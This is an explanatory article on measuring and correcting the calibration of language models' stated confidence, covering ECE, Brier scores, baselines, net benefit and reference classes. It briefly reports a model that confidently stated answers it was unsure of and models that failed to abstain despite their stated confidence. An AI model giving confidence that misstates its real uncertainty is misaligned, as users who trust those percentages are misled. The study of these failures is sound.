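Here *s*(*c*) is the share of right answers that the curve gives at confidence *c*. The average runs over all answers, so common confidence values count more. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* also defines E50 and E90, the median and 90th percentile of the same differences. E90 is useful if most percentages are nearly right but a few are badly wrong. In the running example, every difference is 0.15, so all three measures are 0.15.

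The ICI avoids arbitrary groups, but its value depends on the smoothing method. When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, most of the smoothed curve is a guess about values it never stated. In the running example, the curve would suggest a success rate for answers at 85% confidence, although the model gave no answers at that level.

Some researchers also test whether miscalibration is statistically significant. Van Calster and colleagues advise against relying on such tests, including the once popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test. These tests can miss serious miscalibration in a small study and detect trivial errors in a very large one, and their p-values don't show whether the percentages are too high or too low.

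### What the expected calibration error leaves out

Most papers on language models summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the tester groups answers by confidence, often into ten bins of equal width, and averages the absolute gaps between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. For the running example, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.15.

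Because the ECE ignores the sign of each gap, very different models can have the same score. The table compares the running example with two other invented models.

| | Running example | Too extreme | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confident answers | 600 at 95%, 80% right | 500 at 95%, 80% right | 600 at 65%, 80% right |
| Less confident answers | 400 at 70%, 55% right | 500 at 45%, 60% right | 400 at 40%, 55% right |
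| Average confidence | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| O:E ratio | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Calibration intercept | −1.06 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Calibration slope | 0.57 | 0.31 | 1.16 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A user should trust the first model less than its percentages suggest and the third model more. For the second model, the right adjustment depends on the answer. A user can learn this from the O:E ratio and slope, but not from the ECE alone.

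The score also depends on the width of the bins. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 82% confidence, of which 92% are right, and 500 at 88%, of which 78% are right. With ten bins, all 1,000 answers fall into the bin from 80 to 90%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.10. Wide bins can hide errors, while very narrow bins contain few answers and produce large gaps by chance. If a model uses only a few round numbers, the tester can give each number its own bin.

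A model that always states its average accuracy has an ECE of zero, as Wang and colleagues noted. Uniformly high confidence can also produce a good ECE on an easy test. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges this limitation but still reports ECE. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of school science questions correctly and had an ECE of only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for finding the errors.

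The same study tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions. The larger models in each family generally had a lower ECE, mainly because their higher accuracy was closer to their stated confidence. Median confidence hardly changed with size and was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets, so the lower ECE doesn't show that the larger models were better at judging their own answers.

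### How many answers a test needs

Even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE above zero in a finite test. In a group of *n* answers with a true success rate *p*, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) between the observed success rate and *p*. Suppose a model gives 40 answers at each of five confidence levels (60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%), and its true success rate at each level equals its stated confidence. Its expected ECE is still about 0.05, so a test this small can't distinguish good calibration from excellent calibration.

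Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how much calibration curves can vary in small studies, using a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assumed its predictions were perfectly calibrated and simulated 100 studies with 100 patients each. At a predicted risk of 90%, the calibration curves gave observed risks ranging from about 60% to 100%.

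The rule of thumb calls for at least 100 cases in the smaller outcome group to estimate the calibration slope and at least 200 to draw a calibration curve. The most accurate model in ConfidenceBench made about 35 errors in 200 questions, so it would need nearly 600 questions to make 100 errors and nearly 1,200 to make 200. A model with 95% accuracy would need 4,000 questions to make 200 errors.

With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the running example's slope is about 0.43 to 0.70. With 200 questions in the same proportions, it widens to 0.27 to 0.86, but the interval for the O:E ratio is only 0.75 to 0.90. So 200 questions would be enough to establish that this model is overconfident on average, but not to estimate precisely how much too extreme its percentages are. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues accepts that small studies may report only the intercept and slope, without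 the curve.

Riley and colleagues prefer calculating the sample size for each model to using rules of thumb. For the covid-19 model, they wanted a 95% interval for the slope no wider than 0.3, which required 949 patients, 408 of whom would deteriorate. Estimating the AUROC as precisely as they wanted took only 347 patients. They also found that estimating the slope takes a larger sample when predictions cover a narrower range, which is a problem for testers of language models. If a well-calibrated model states 95% for three fifths of its answers and 70% for the rest, a tester would need about 1,800 questions to meet the same standard for the slope.

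### Correcting the percentages

A tester who has enough graded answers can use the slope equation to correct a model's future percentages. Clinical statisticians call this logistic recalibration, and it is essentially the same as Platt scaling. In the running example, the corrected log-odds are −0.28 + 0.57 × the stated log-odds, which turns 95% into 80% and 70% into 55%. The ECE drops to zero and the Brier score from 0.2175 to 0.195. (The fit is perfect only because the equation has two adjustable numbers and the model uses two confidence values. A fair test of the correction needs new questions.)

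The AUROC remains 0.643 because a correction with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. *Provable Limits* proves that any set of answers a user can select with a threshold on the corrected percentages could already be selected with some threshold on the original ones.

Temperature scaling, another common correction, adjusts only the slope, with no constant. It can't move a percentage from one side of 50% to the other, so it is unsuitable for a model that states high confidence but is usually wrong. On the science questions, Gemma3-1B was right 25.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. But the model's AUROC was 0.516, meaning its percentages barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so Platt scaling mostly lowered them to about the model's average accuracy.

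Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases as stated confidence increases, but it often merges different confidence values into one step. In the same study, it reduced the average number of distinct values from 20.2 to 5.3, which left users with fewer thresholds to choose from.

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Olmo-3-7B's stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 0.380 to 0.014. Stating 3% confidence for every answer would have achieved almost the same result, because the model could answer only about 3% of these questions, judging by the paper's figure for random confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original ECE was already 0.014, and the correction raised it slightly to 0.019.

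### Reasoning models and frontier models

Recalibration changes the percentages after the model has stated them. Developers can also train a model to state percentages that better match its success rates. Wang and colleagues tried this in September 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). They trained it on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight of other questions.

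One method used the reward described in the first section, which depends on both correctness and calibration. Examples of suitable confidence prepared the model for this training. Each practice question had 50 answers, and each answer's target confidence was halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). The examples were balanced so that low targets were as common as high ones.

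| Additional training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Examples only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
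| Examples, then the combined reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Without additional training, the model was severely overconfident. Assuming it was almost never underconfident, its average confidence was about 94% in mathematics and 92% on the other questions, even though its accuracy on the two differed by 14 points. Training for correctness alone hardly helped. The combined reward more than halved the expected calibration error in mathematics, but the model's confidence still fell too little on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

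Combining the examples with the reward worked best and, unlike recalibration, also improved the ranking. On the other questions, the examples alone improved calibration (lower ECE) but worsened the ranking (lower AUROC). Even the best version still had a large ECE outside mathematics, at 0.182.

There are fewer calibration figures for the largest models. Scale Labs asks models for their confidence on the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam and reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles the ECE but squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count more. The February 2026 results below are from an encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the approximate error for a model with the same accuracy that always stated 100%.

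| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error at constant 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |

The three models have similar calibration errors. Gemini's is almost as large as it would have been if the model had always stated 100% confidence, while the other two models expressed noticeably more doubt. Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of the calibration errors. The article cites a FutureHouse investigation suggesting that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. All three models now have successors.

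System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often cover confidence without comparing stated percentages with success rates. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". Its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Such results are relevant to honesty, but counts of right, wrong and withheld answers can't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

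A newer result, GPT-6 Astra's ECE of 0.058 on the forecasting test FABench, comes from only 287 questions. With ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.06 on average on a test of that size, so Astra's score may be indistinguishable from perfect calibration.

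## Baselines and the value of confidence for decisions

The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *z*)² over all answers, where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the running example scores 0.2175. A right answer at 95% confidence adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total, but a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The 120 wrong answers at 95% therefore account for half of the score.

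### Comparison with a null model

Whether a Brier score of 0.2175 is good depends on how often the model is right. A null model, which gives every answer a confidence equal to the overall success rate *p*, has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but, as *Risk prediction for individual patients* points out, only 0.09 when *p* is 10%. A low Brier score can therefore come from good ranking, good calibration, or questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

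The scaled Brier score uses the null model as its zero point:

scaled Brier score = 1 − (Brier score / null model's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a scaled score of 1. In the running example, the language model is right 70% of the time, so the null model puts 70% on every answer and has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The language model's Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.2175, so its scaled score is 1 − 0.2175 / 0.21, or about −0.04. Recalibration lowers its Brier score to 0.195 and raises its scaled score to about 0.07.

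Confidence can be informative even when the score is negative. In terms of Murphy's split, the scaled score is (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, which is (0.015 − 0.0225) / 0.21 in the example. The model's percentages separate better answers from worse ones, but their calibration error (the reliability term) is larger than their resolution.

In *The index of prediction accuracy*, Kattan and Gerds (2018) recommend the scaled score partly because it separates useless forecasts from harmful ones. For example, suppose 70% of a set of answers are right, and three forecasters have no ability to rank them. The first always states 70%, the second states a random number between 0 and 100%, and the third tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 100%. All three have an AUROC of 0.5, but their expected scaled scores are 0, −0.59 and −1.38.

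Real models can do far worse than the null model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, on 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. The last column below is resolution divided by uncertainty, which is roughly the best score that recalibration could achieve.

| Questions | Accuracy | Brier score | Null model | Scaled score | Best after recalibration |
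|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.455 | 0.207 | −1.20 | 0.19 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.416 | 0.249 | −0.67 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.532 | 0.067 | −6.94 | 0.01 |

(The Brier scores cover only replies with a usable confidence, so the null model's score doesn't exactly match the accuracy.)

The scores of −1.20 and −6.94 reflect different problems. On EntityQuestions, the percentages were much too high, but the confidence still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.812. On SimpleQA, the confidence contained almost no information about which answers were right. Only one SimpleQA answer in fifteen was right, so the null model, which states 7% every time, is hard to beat. Even a classifier that read Qwen's internal state failed to beat it there, though the classifier did much better than stated confidence on the other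 sets. A second model, Ministral-3-8B, scored below the null model on all four sets.

When a test mixes common and rare events, the ranking of forecasters can also depend on how their scores are scaled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) imagines 50 events with a 50% chance of happening and 50 rare ones with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the others has a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves the Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall, which is better. Dividing both scores by one overall null score leaves that order unchanged. Scaling each group separately and averaging the results reverses it, giving the first forecaster 0.5 and the second 0.2, where higher is better. Neither order is wrong, since a user may care more about rare events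 or about close calls.

### The PiPS2 scores recalculated

The doctors and nurses in PiPS2 look much better or worse depending on the baseline. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* describes the same null model as Kattan and Gerds, which gives every patient the overall probability of survival. It reports scaled scores for the doctors of 0.984 at 1 day, 0.720 at 30 days and 0.578 at 60 days, but these do not follow from that null model and the paper's own Brier scores.

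At 30 days, 60.3% of the patients were alive, and the doctors' Brier score was 0.169. The null model's Brier score is 0.603 × 0.397 = 0.239, which gives a scaled score of 1 − 0.169 / 0.239 = 0.29. The printed scaled score of 0.720 equals 1 − 0.169 / 0.603. A forecaster who gives every patient a 0% chance of surviving has a Brier score of 0.603, because the squared error is 1 for each survivor and 0 for everyone else. Using this forecaster as the baseline reproduces all twelve printed scores to within about 0.002, close to what rounding allows.

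| | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients alive | 97.5% | 94.1% | 86.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 43.2% |
| Doctors' Brier score | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.169 | 0.183 |
| Null model's Brier score | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.239 | 0.245 |
| Doctors' scaled score as printed | 0.984 | 0.962 | 0.921 | 0.828 | 0.720 | 0.578 |
| Doctors against "everyone dies" | 0.984 | 0.962 | 0.919 | 0.828 | 0.720 | 0.576 |
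| Doctors against the null model | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Nurses against the null model | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Predicting that every palliative care patient will die by tomorrow is a very weak baseline. A forecaster who gave every patient a 97.5% chance of surviving the first day would score 0.975 on the printed scale, barely less than the doctors' 0.984.

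The recalculation leaves some of the paper's conclusions intact. Doctors and nurses still beat the null model at every date, and doctors still beat nurses. But the paper also concludes that accuracy improves steadily as the predicted date gets closer, and most of that trend disappears. The Brier score is tiny at one day mainly because so few patients die in a day. Against the null model, the doctors did best at seven days. (The one-day figure is very uncertain. The published confidence interval for the Brier score, 0.013 to 0.020, corresponds to scaled scores from about 0.47 down to 0.18.)

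Scores of 0.25 to 0.41 are still respectable. Kattan and Gerds's own example, a seven-variable model that predicts whether prostate cancer will progress within a year, scored only about 0.07. But they caution that scores from different populations aren't easily comparable.

### ConfidenceBench against two baselines

In PiPS2, everyone forecast the same deaths, so doctors and nurses can be compared with the same null model. In ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, each forecaster rated its own answers, so the baseline is harder to choose.

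The benchmark has 50 questions in each of four categories. Spatial questions describe physical situations, such as what happens to a marble in a mug with a hole when someone turns the mug over. Mathematics questions need several exact steps, and word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known text. "Unknowable" questions concern facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer answered all 200 questions, with internet access and one minute per question.

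ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every Brier score with 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options at 25% confidence. The table shows scaled scores against that baseline and against a null model set at each forecaster's own accuracy, for the volunteer and a selection of the 15 models.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Scaled, fixed baseline | Scaled, own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
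| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | −0.96 | −0.48 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer look equal against the fixed baseline, but the volunteer does much better against a baseline set to each one's own accuracy, scoring 0.50 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.28. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do worse than the fixed baseline but better than the one set to their own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does badly against both, because nearly all its stated confidence was either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether it was right.

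The fixed baseline represents a forecaster who knows nothing. It is the same for everyone, so a model gets credit for knowing more answers as well as for stating its confidence well. That suits someone choosing between models, who wants both. But a model can get some of this credit without judging individual answers. If Gemini had stated 82.7% every time, its Brier score would have been 0.143, and it would still have scored 0.24 against the fixed baseline. The volunteer would have scored −0.11 by stating 70.5% every time.

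A null model at the forecaster's own accuracy removes that credit. It suits a user who has already chosen a model, knows roughly how often it is right, and wants to know what the stated confidence adds. (The null model has a small unfair advantage, since it uses the success rate from the test itself. A stricter comparison would use the rate from an earlier test.)

However, with this baseline, a model can improve and still score lower. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions with 95% accuracy and guesses the other 500 with 25% accuracy. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its scaled score is 0.51. A successor learns 450 of the answers that the first model guessed, so it has 95% accuracy on 950 questions and 25% on the other 50. It makes 85 errors instead of 400 and is still perfectly calibrated, but its scaled score falls to 0.30 because low confidence is a useful warning for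 far fewer of its answers. The same effect may partly explain Gemini's lower score.

The own-accuracy baseline doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy, either. If two models always state 95% and are right 60% and 80% of the time, their scaled scores are −0.51 and −0.14. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that such a difference comes from answering more questions correctly, not from using confidence better. One of their remedies is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which typically kept 78% of the questions. After such adjustments, the model that had looked better calibrated often looked worse. Their objection is strongest when the aim is to test whether a new model recognises its errors better. A user choosing between the two models in the example still has good reason to prefer the more accurate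 one, because its stated 95% is closer to how often it is right.

Brier-based rankings can be almost the same as accuracy rankings. *XDecideBench* (2026) uses a scaled Brier score as its main measure, and on its development questions that score and chance-corrected accuracy ranked ten models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.96). A benchmark meant to assess confidence should therefore report both baselines along with accuracy.

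The comparison with the volunteer also has limits. It relies on one person, who answered each question once. The paper gives the volunteer's accuracy as 92% on spatial questions, 88% in mathematics, 56% on word lookup and 28% on unknowable questions. These figures average 66%, not the reported 70.5%, so at least one of these five numbers must be wrong. Using 66% would raise the volunteer's scaled score to 0.53, which doesn't change the comparison with Gemini. Part of the score also comes from recognising the kind of question. A null model that used the volunteer's accuracy in each category as its confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.157, and the volunteer's scaled score against that baseline is 0.33.

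### A shared baseline needs a shared event

When every model forecasts the same outside events, there is no need to choose between baselines. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* asked five models for the probability that each of 300 prediction-market questions would resolve to "yes". Since 40% of the questions did, the null model's Brier score is 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better, with a score of 0.227. The other four did worse than the null model, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.433, which gives a scaled score of about −0.80. The paper concludes that the four did worse than uninformed guessing.

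For GPT-5.2, that conclusion is probably mistaken. Of its 300 probabilities, 299 were 50% or higher. If those were probabilities of "yes", its answers should have been "yes" almost every time and right about 40% of the time. But its separate yes-or-no answers were right 65.3% of the time, so many of them must have been "no". Most likely, the model stated its confidence in its own answer, whether "yes" or "no", and the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". If so, its average confidence of 80.1% was about 15 points above its accuracy, which is ordinary overconfidence. Claude gave 177 probabilities below 50%, as expected if it followed the instruction.

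### Deciding which answers to check

Beating a null model doesn't establish that confidence is worth acting on, and Kattan and Gerds acknowledge that their index doesn't measure the value of a decision. Clinical researchers use net benefit for that purpose. To apply it to a language model, take a wrong answer as the event and a human check as the action. The user sets a threshold *t* and checks every answer whose stated chance of being wrong is at least *t*. Then

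net benefit = (errors caught − needless checks × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / number of answers

The threshold depends on costs. If a check costs $1 and an uncaught error costs $10, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is at least 10%. At that threshold *t* / (1 − *t*) is 1/9, so nine needless checks cancel out one caught error. (This assumes that the checker spots every error. If the checker spots only 80% of them, the threshold rises to 12.5%.)

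In the running example, the stated chance of being wrong is 5% for 600 answers and 30% for the other 400. At a 10% threshold, the user checks only those 400 answers, catching 180 errors and making 220 needless checks. The net benefit is 0.18 − 0.22 / 9 = 0.156. Checking all 1,000 answers gives 0.3 − 0.7 / 9 = 0.222, so the user would do better to ignore the stated confidence and check everything. At a 25% threshold, the net benefit is 0.107 when the user acts on the stated confidence and 0.067 when the user checks everything.

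| Threshold | Acting on stated confidence | Checking everything | Checking nothing | Acting on recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.156 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 25% | 0.107 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.107 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.167 | 0 | 0.033 |

The same 600 confident answers account for the first two results. Leaving them unchecked avoids 480 needless checks but misses 120 errors. At the 10% threshold, avoiding 480 needless checks justifies missing only about 53 errors, so it is better to check these answers. At the 25% threshold, it justifies missing up to 160, which is more than the 120 actually missed.

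The running example's confidence has a negative scaled Brier score because its Brier score is worse than the null model's, but a user with a 25% threshold should still prefer it. The null model assigns every answer a 30% chance of being wrong, so this user would check everything, for a net benefit of 0.067. Using the running example's confidence instead gives a net benefit of 0.107.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside lines for checking everything and checking nothing. It is more informative than the net benefit at a single threshold because users differ in how they weigh missed errors against unnecessary checks. *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple way to interpret the curve. Using confidence to choose which answers to check is better than checking nothing if the error rate among the checked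 answers is above the threshold, and better than checking everything if the error rate among the unchecked answers is below it. In the example, 20% of the unchecked answers are wrong, so using confidence is better than checking everything at a 25% threshold but not at a 10% one.

### When wrong percentages do no harm

In the running example, recalibration raises the stated chance of error from 5% to 20% in one group and from 30% to 45% in the other. Neither change crosses a 25% threshold, so a user with that threshold checks the same 400 answers and gains nothing from recalibration. Miscalibration affects a decision only when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold.

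For this model, the stated and corrected percentages lead to different checks only in two ranges of thresholds. With thresholds between 5% and 20%, the user wrongly leaves the 600 confident answers unchecked. With thresholds between 30% and 45%, the user wrongly leaves the other 400 unchecked. This model has only two confidence values, but the same principle holds for any number.

The ovarian tumour model that Van Calster and colleagues use as their example shows that miscalibration can be harmless in clinical practice. The model's risk estimates were too low overall, but doctors usually use a 10% threshold for advanced surgery, and only 20 of the 316 women below it (6.3%) had a malignant tumour. Using the model would therefore spare 296 women with benign tumours the more extensive operation, but would miss 20 malignancies. Its net benefit was 0.44, slightly above the 0.43 for operating extensively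 on everyone. It also beat both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians considered reasonable.

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a curve to the plot to show the highest net benefit that recalibration alone could achieve. The last column of the table gives these values for the running example. If there is a gap between the two curves at the thresholds that matter, recalibration is worth the effort. If there is no gap but the net benefit is still low, the tester needs confidence that ranks the answers better.

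Small tests make these comparisons uncertain. With 1,000 answers, the error rate among the 600 confident ones has a 95% interval of about 17 to 23%, so the result at a 25% threshold is reasonably safe. With 200 answers in the same proportions, the interval widens to about 13 to 27%, so checking everything might be better at that threshold.

### Averaging over many thresholds

Millard and colleagues explain that the Brier score equals a user's average loss across all thresholds from 0 to 100%, provided the user acts on the stated probabilities and the losses from a missed error and a needless check always add up to the same total. In the running example, this average is exactly 0.2175. About two thirds of it comes from thresholds above 30%, where the user checks nothing. The Brier score therefore depends heavily on thresholds that are irrelevant to someone for whom errors are very harmful.

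*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages over thresholds differently. Its Behavioral Alignment Score is defined for a hypothetical system that answers if its confidence reaches a threshold *t* and otherwise abstains. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −*t* / (1 − *t*), and abstaining scores 0. For an answer with confidence *c*, the average score over all values of *t* is *c* if the answer is right and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) if it is wrong.

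The running example scores 0.27 on this measure, the null model 0.34 and the recalibrated model 0.36, which is the same order as for the Brier score. The main difference is that this measure penalizes very confident errors more heavily. A wrong answer at 95% loses 2.0 and one at 99.9% loses 5.9, while the Brier score adds at most 1 per answer. At 100% the loss is infinite, so the tester has to choose a lower value to replace 100%, as for the calibration slope.

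Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them now old. All twelve scored below 0 on SimpleQA, which is worse than a system that always abstained. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and scored −5.06, which is possible only if it gave some wrong answers with about 99.9% confidence or more. The score averages over every threshold, which is reasonable when nobody knows how people will use a model. A hospital or law firm that knows how serious a wrong answer would be would learn more from the net benefit at its own threshold, or from a weighted version of the score, which Wu and colleagues also describe.

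All these calculations assume that somebody applies the threshold consistently, which a model may not do. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models under pressure to abstain failed to do so even though their stated confidence remained as well calibrated as before. A developer can avoid this problem by having the model state a percentage for every answer and using ordinary software to select which answers go to a human.

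## Which questions a stated probability refers to

A user who doesn't check an answer because the model gave it 95% confidence is assuming that about 95% of such answers are right. "Such answers" could mean all answers the model gives with 95% confidence, only the medical ones, or only those about drug doses for children, and the share of right answers may differ between these groups. A probability's reference class is the group in which the share of right answers is meant to match that probability.

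### One patient, many groups

*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes a medical example that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach used to explain the problem. A forty-year-old man has tuberculosis, and we want to know the probability of his death. He belongs to many groups with different death rates, including forty-year-old men and people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics".

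Narrow classes rarely have reliable statistics. Suppose 1% of forty-year-old men and 20% of people with tuberculosis die within a year. The records contain only six forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, two of whom died. That is 33%, but with six patients the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The doctor has to choose between the reliable 20% figure, which ignores the man's age, and an unreliable figure for people like him.

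Clinicians often explain a risk as a frequency, so that a 40% risk of death means 40 deaths among 100 similar patients, but "similar" can mean different things. *Development and external validation of prognostic models*, which concerns deaths from heart failure, describes 100 patients with the same characteristics as the patient in question. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* describes 100 women with the same predicted risk, whatever their characteristics. An ordinary calibration plot checks only groups with the same predicted risk. Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to match the observed frequency for every combination of characteristics, which no test can fully establish.

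Researchers also have to decide which characteristics to take into account. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* examined predictions of cardiovascular disease in English primary care. Individual patients' predicted risks changed considerably with the choice of characteristics, the handling of missing data and the adjustment for trends over time. The usual population-wide performance measures did not detect these changes. Extrapolating the results to England suggests that 3.8 million patients could be misclassified as needing statins, depending on the model.

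Some researchers conclude that such a number isn't the patient's own risk. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* advises against telling a patient with an 11% estimate that he has an 11% chance of disease, because the estimate means only that 11 of 100 people with his risk factors will develop it. Höltgen (2026) disagrees in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, using the example of Angelina Jolie. Her doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with the same gene mutation. Höltgen argues that she was right to treat this as her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on how her doctors had classified her. On this view, there is no truer individual number, and people should decide which groups they need predictions to be accurate for.

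The disagreement makes little difference to a tester, who has to name the group in either case.

### Right overall and wrong in every topic

In this invented test, a model answers 200 questions on each of four topics, half of them with 90% confidence and half with 70%.

| Topic | Right at 90% confidence | Right at 70% confidence | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 98 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 91.5% | 80% |
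| History | 96 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 88% | 80% |
| Medicine | 84 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 72% | 80% |
| Law | 82 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 68.5% | 80% |
| All | 360 of 400 | 280 of 400 | 80% | 80% |

Over the whole test, exactly 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right, as are 70% of those given at 70%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero and the calibration plot is perfect. Yet neither percentage matches the model's accuracy within any single topic. A geography teacher would find the model underconfident by 11.5 percentage points, and a lawyer would find it overconfident by the same amount.

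How much this matters depends on the stakes. Höltgen shows that predictions give the right total cost if they match the frequencies within each group of cases with the same stakes. Suppose a wrong answer about law costs $100 and any other wrong answer costs $1. If the stated percentages were right, the model would make 40 errors in each of the four topics, for a total cost of $4,120. It actually makes 63 errors in law and 97 elsewhere, which cost $6,397. The total number of errors is the same as predicted, but the cost is higher because more of them are in law.

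### Calibration within groups of similar questions

Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, turn this concern into a stricter requirement. They start with a fixed rule *β* that assigns every pair of a question *q* and an answer *a* to a group. A model is QA-calibrated if, for every confidence *p* and every group *g*,

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*, *β*(*q*, *a*) = *g*) = *p*

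If *β* puts everything in one group, this is ordinary calibration. The QA-calibration error is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, with each gap calculated separately for each confidence level in each group. In the four-topic example, the gaps average 7 points at 90% confidence and 12.5 points at 70%, so the QA-calibration error is 0.0975, although the ordinary ECE is zero.

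The rule can use topics chosen by hand, but Manggala and colleagues formed their groups automatically. A small language model, DistilBERT, converts each question and answer into a list of 768 numbers. An algorithm then repeatedly splits the collection by the value of one of these numbers, so that similar texts tend to stay together. More splits produce narrower groups. To correct a model's percentages, the researchers replace each one with the success rate of answers in the same group that had similar stated confidence.

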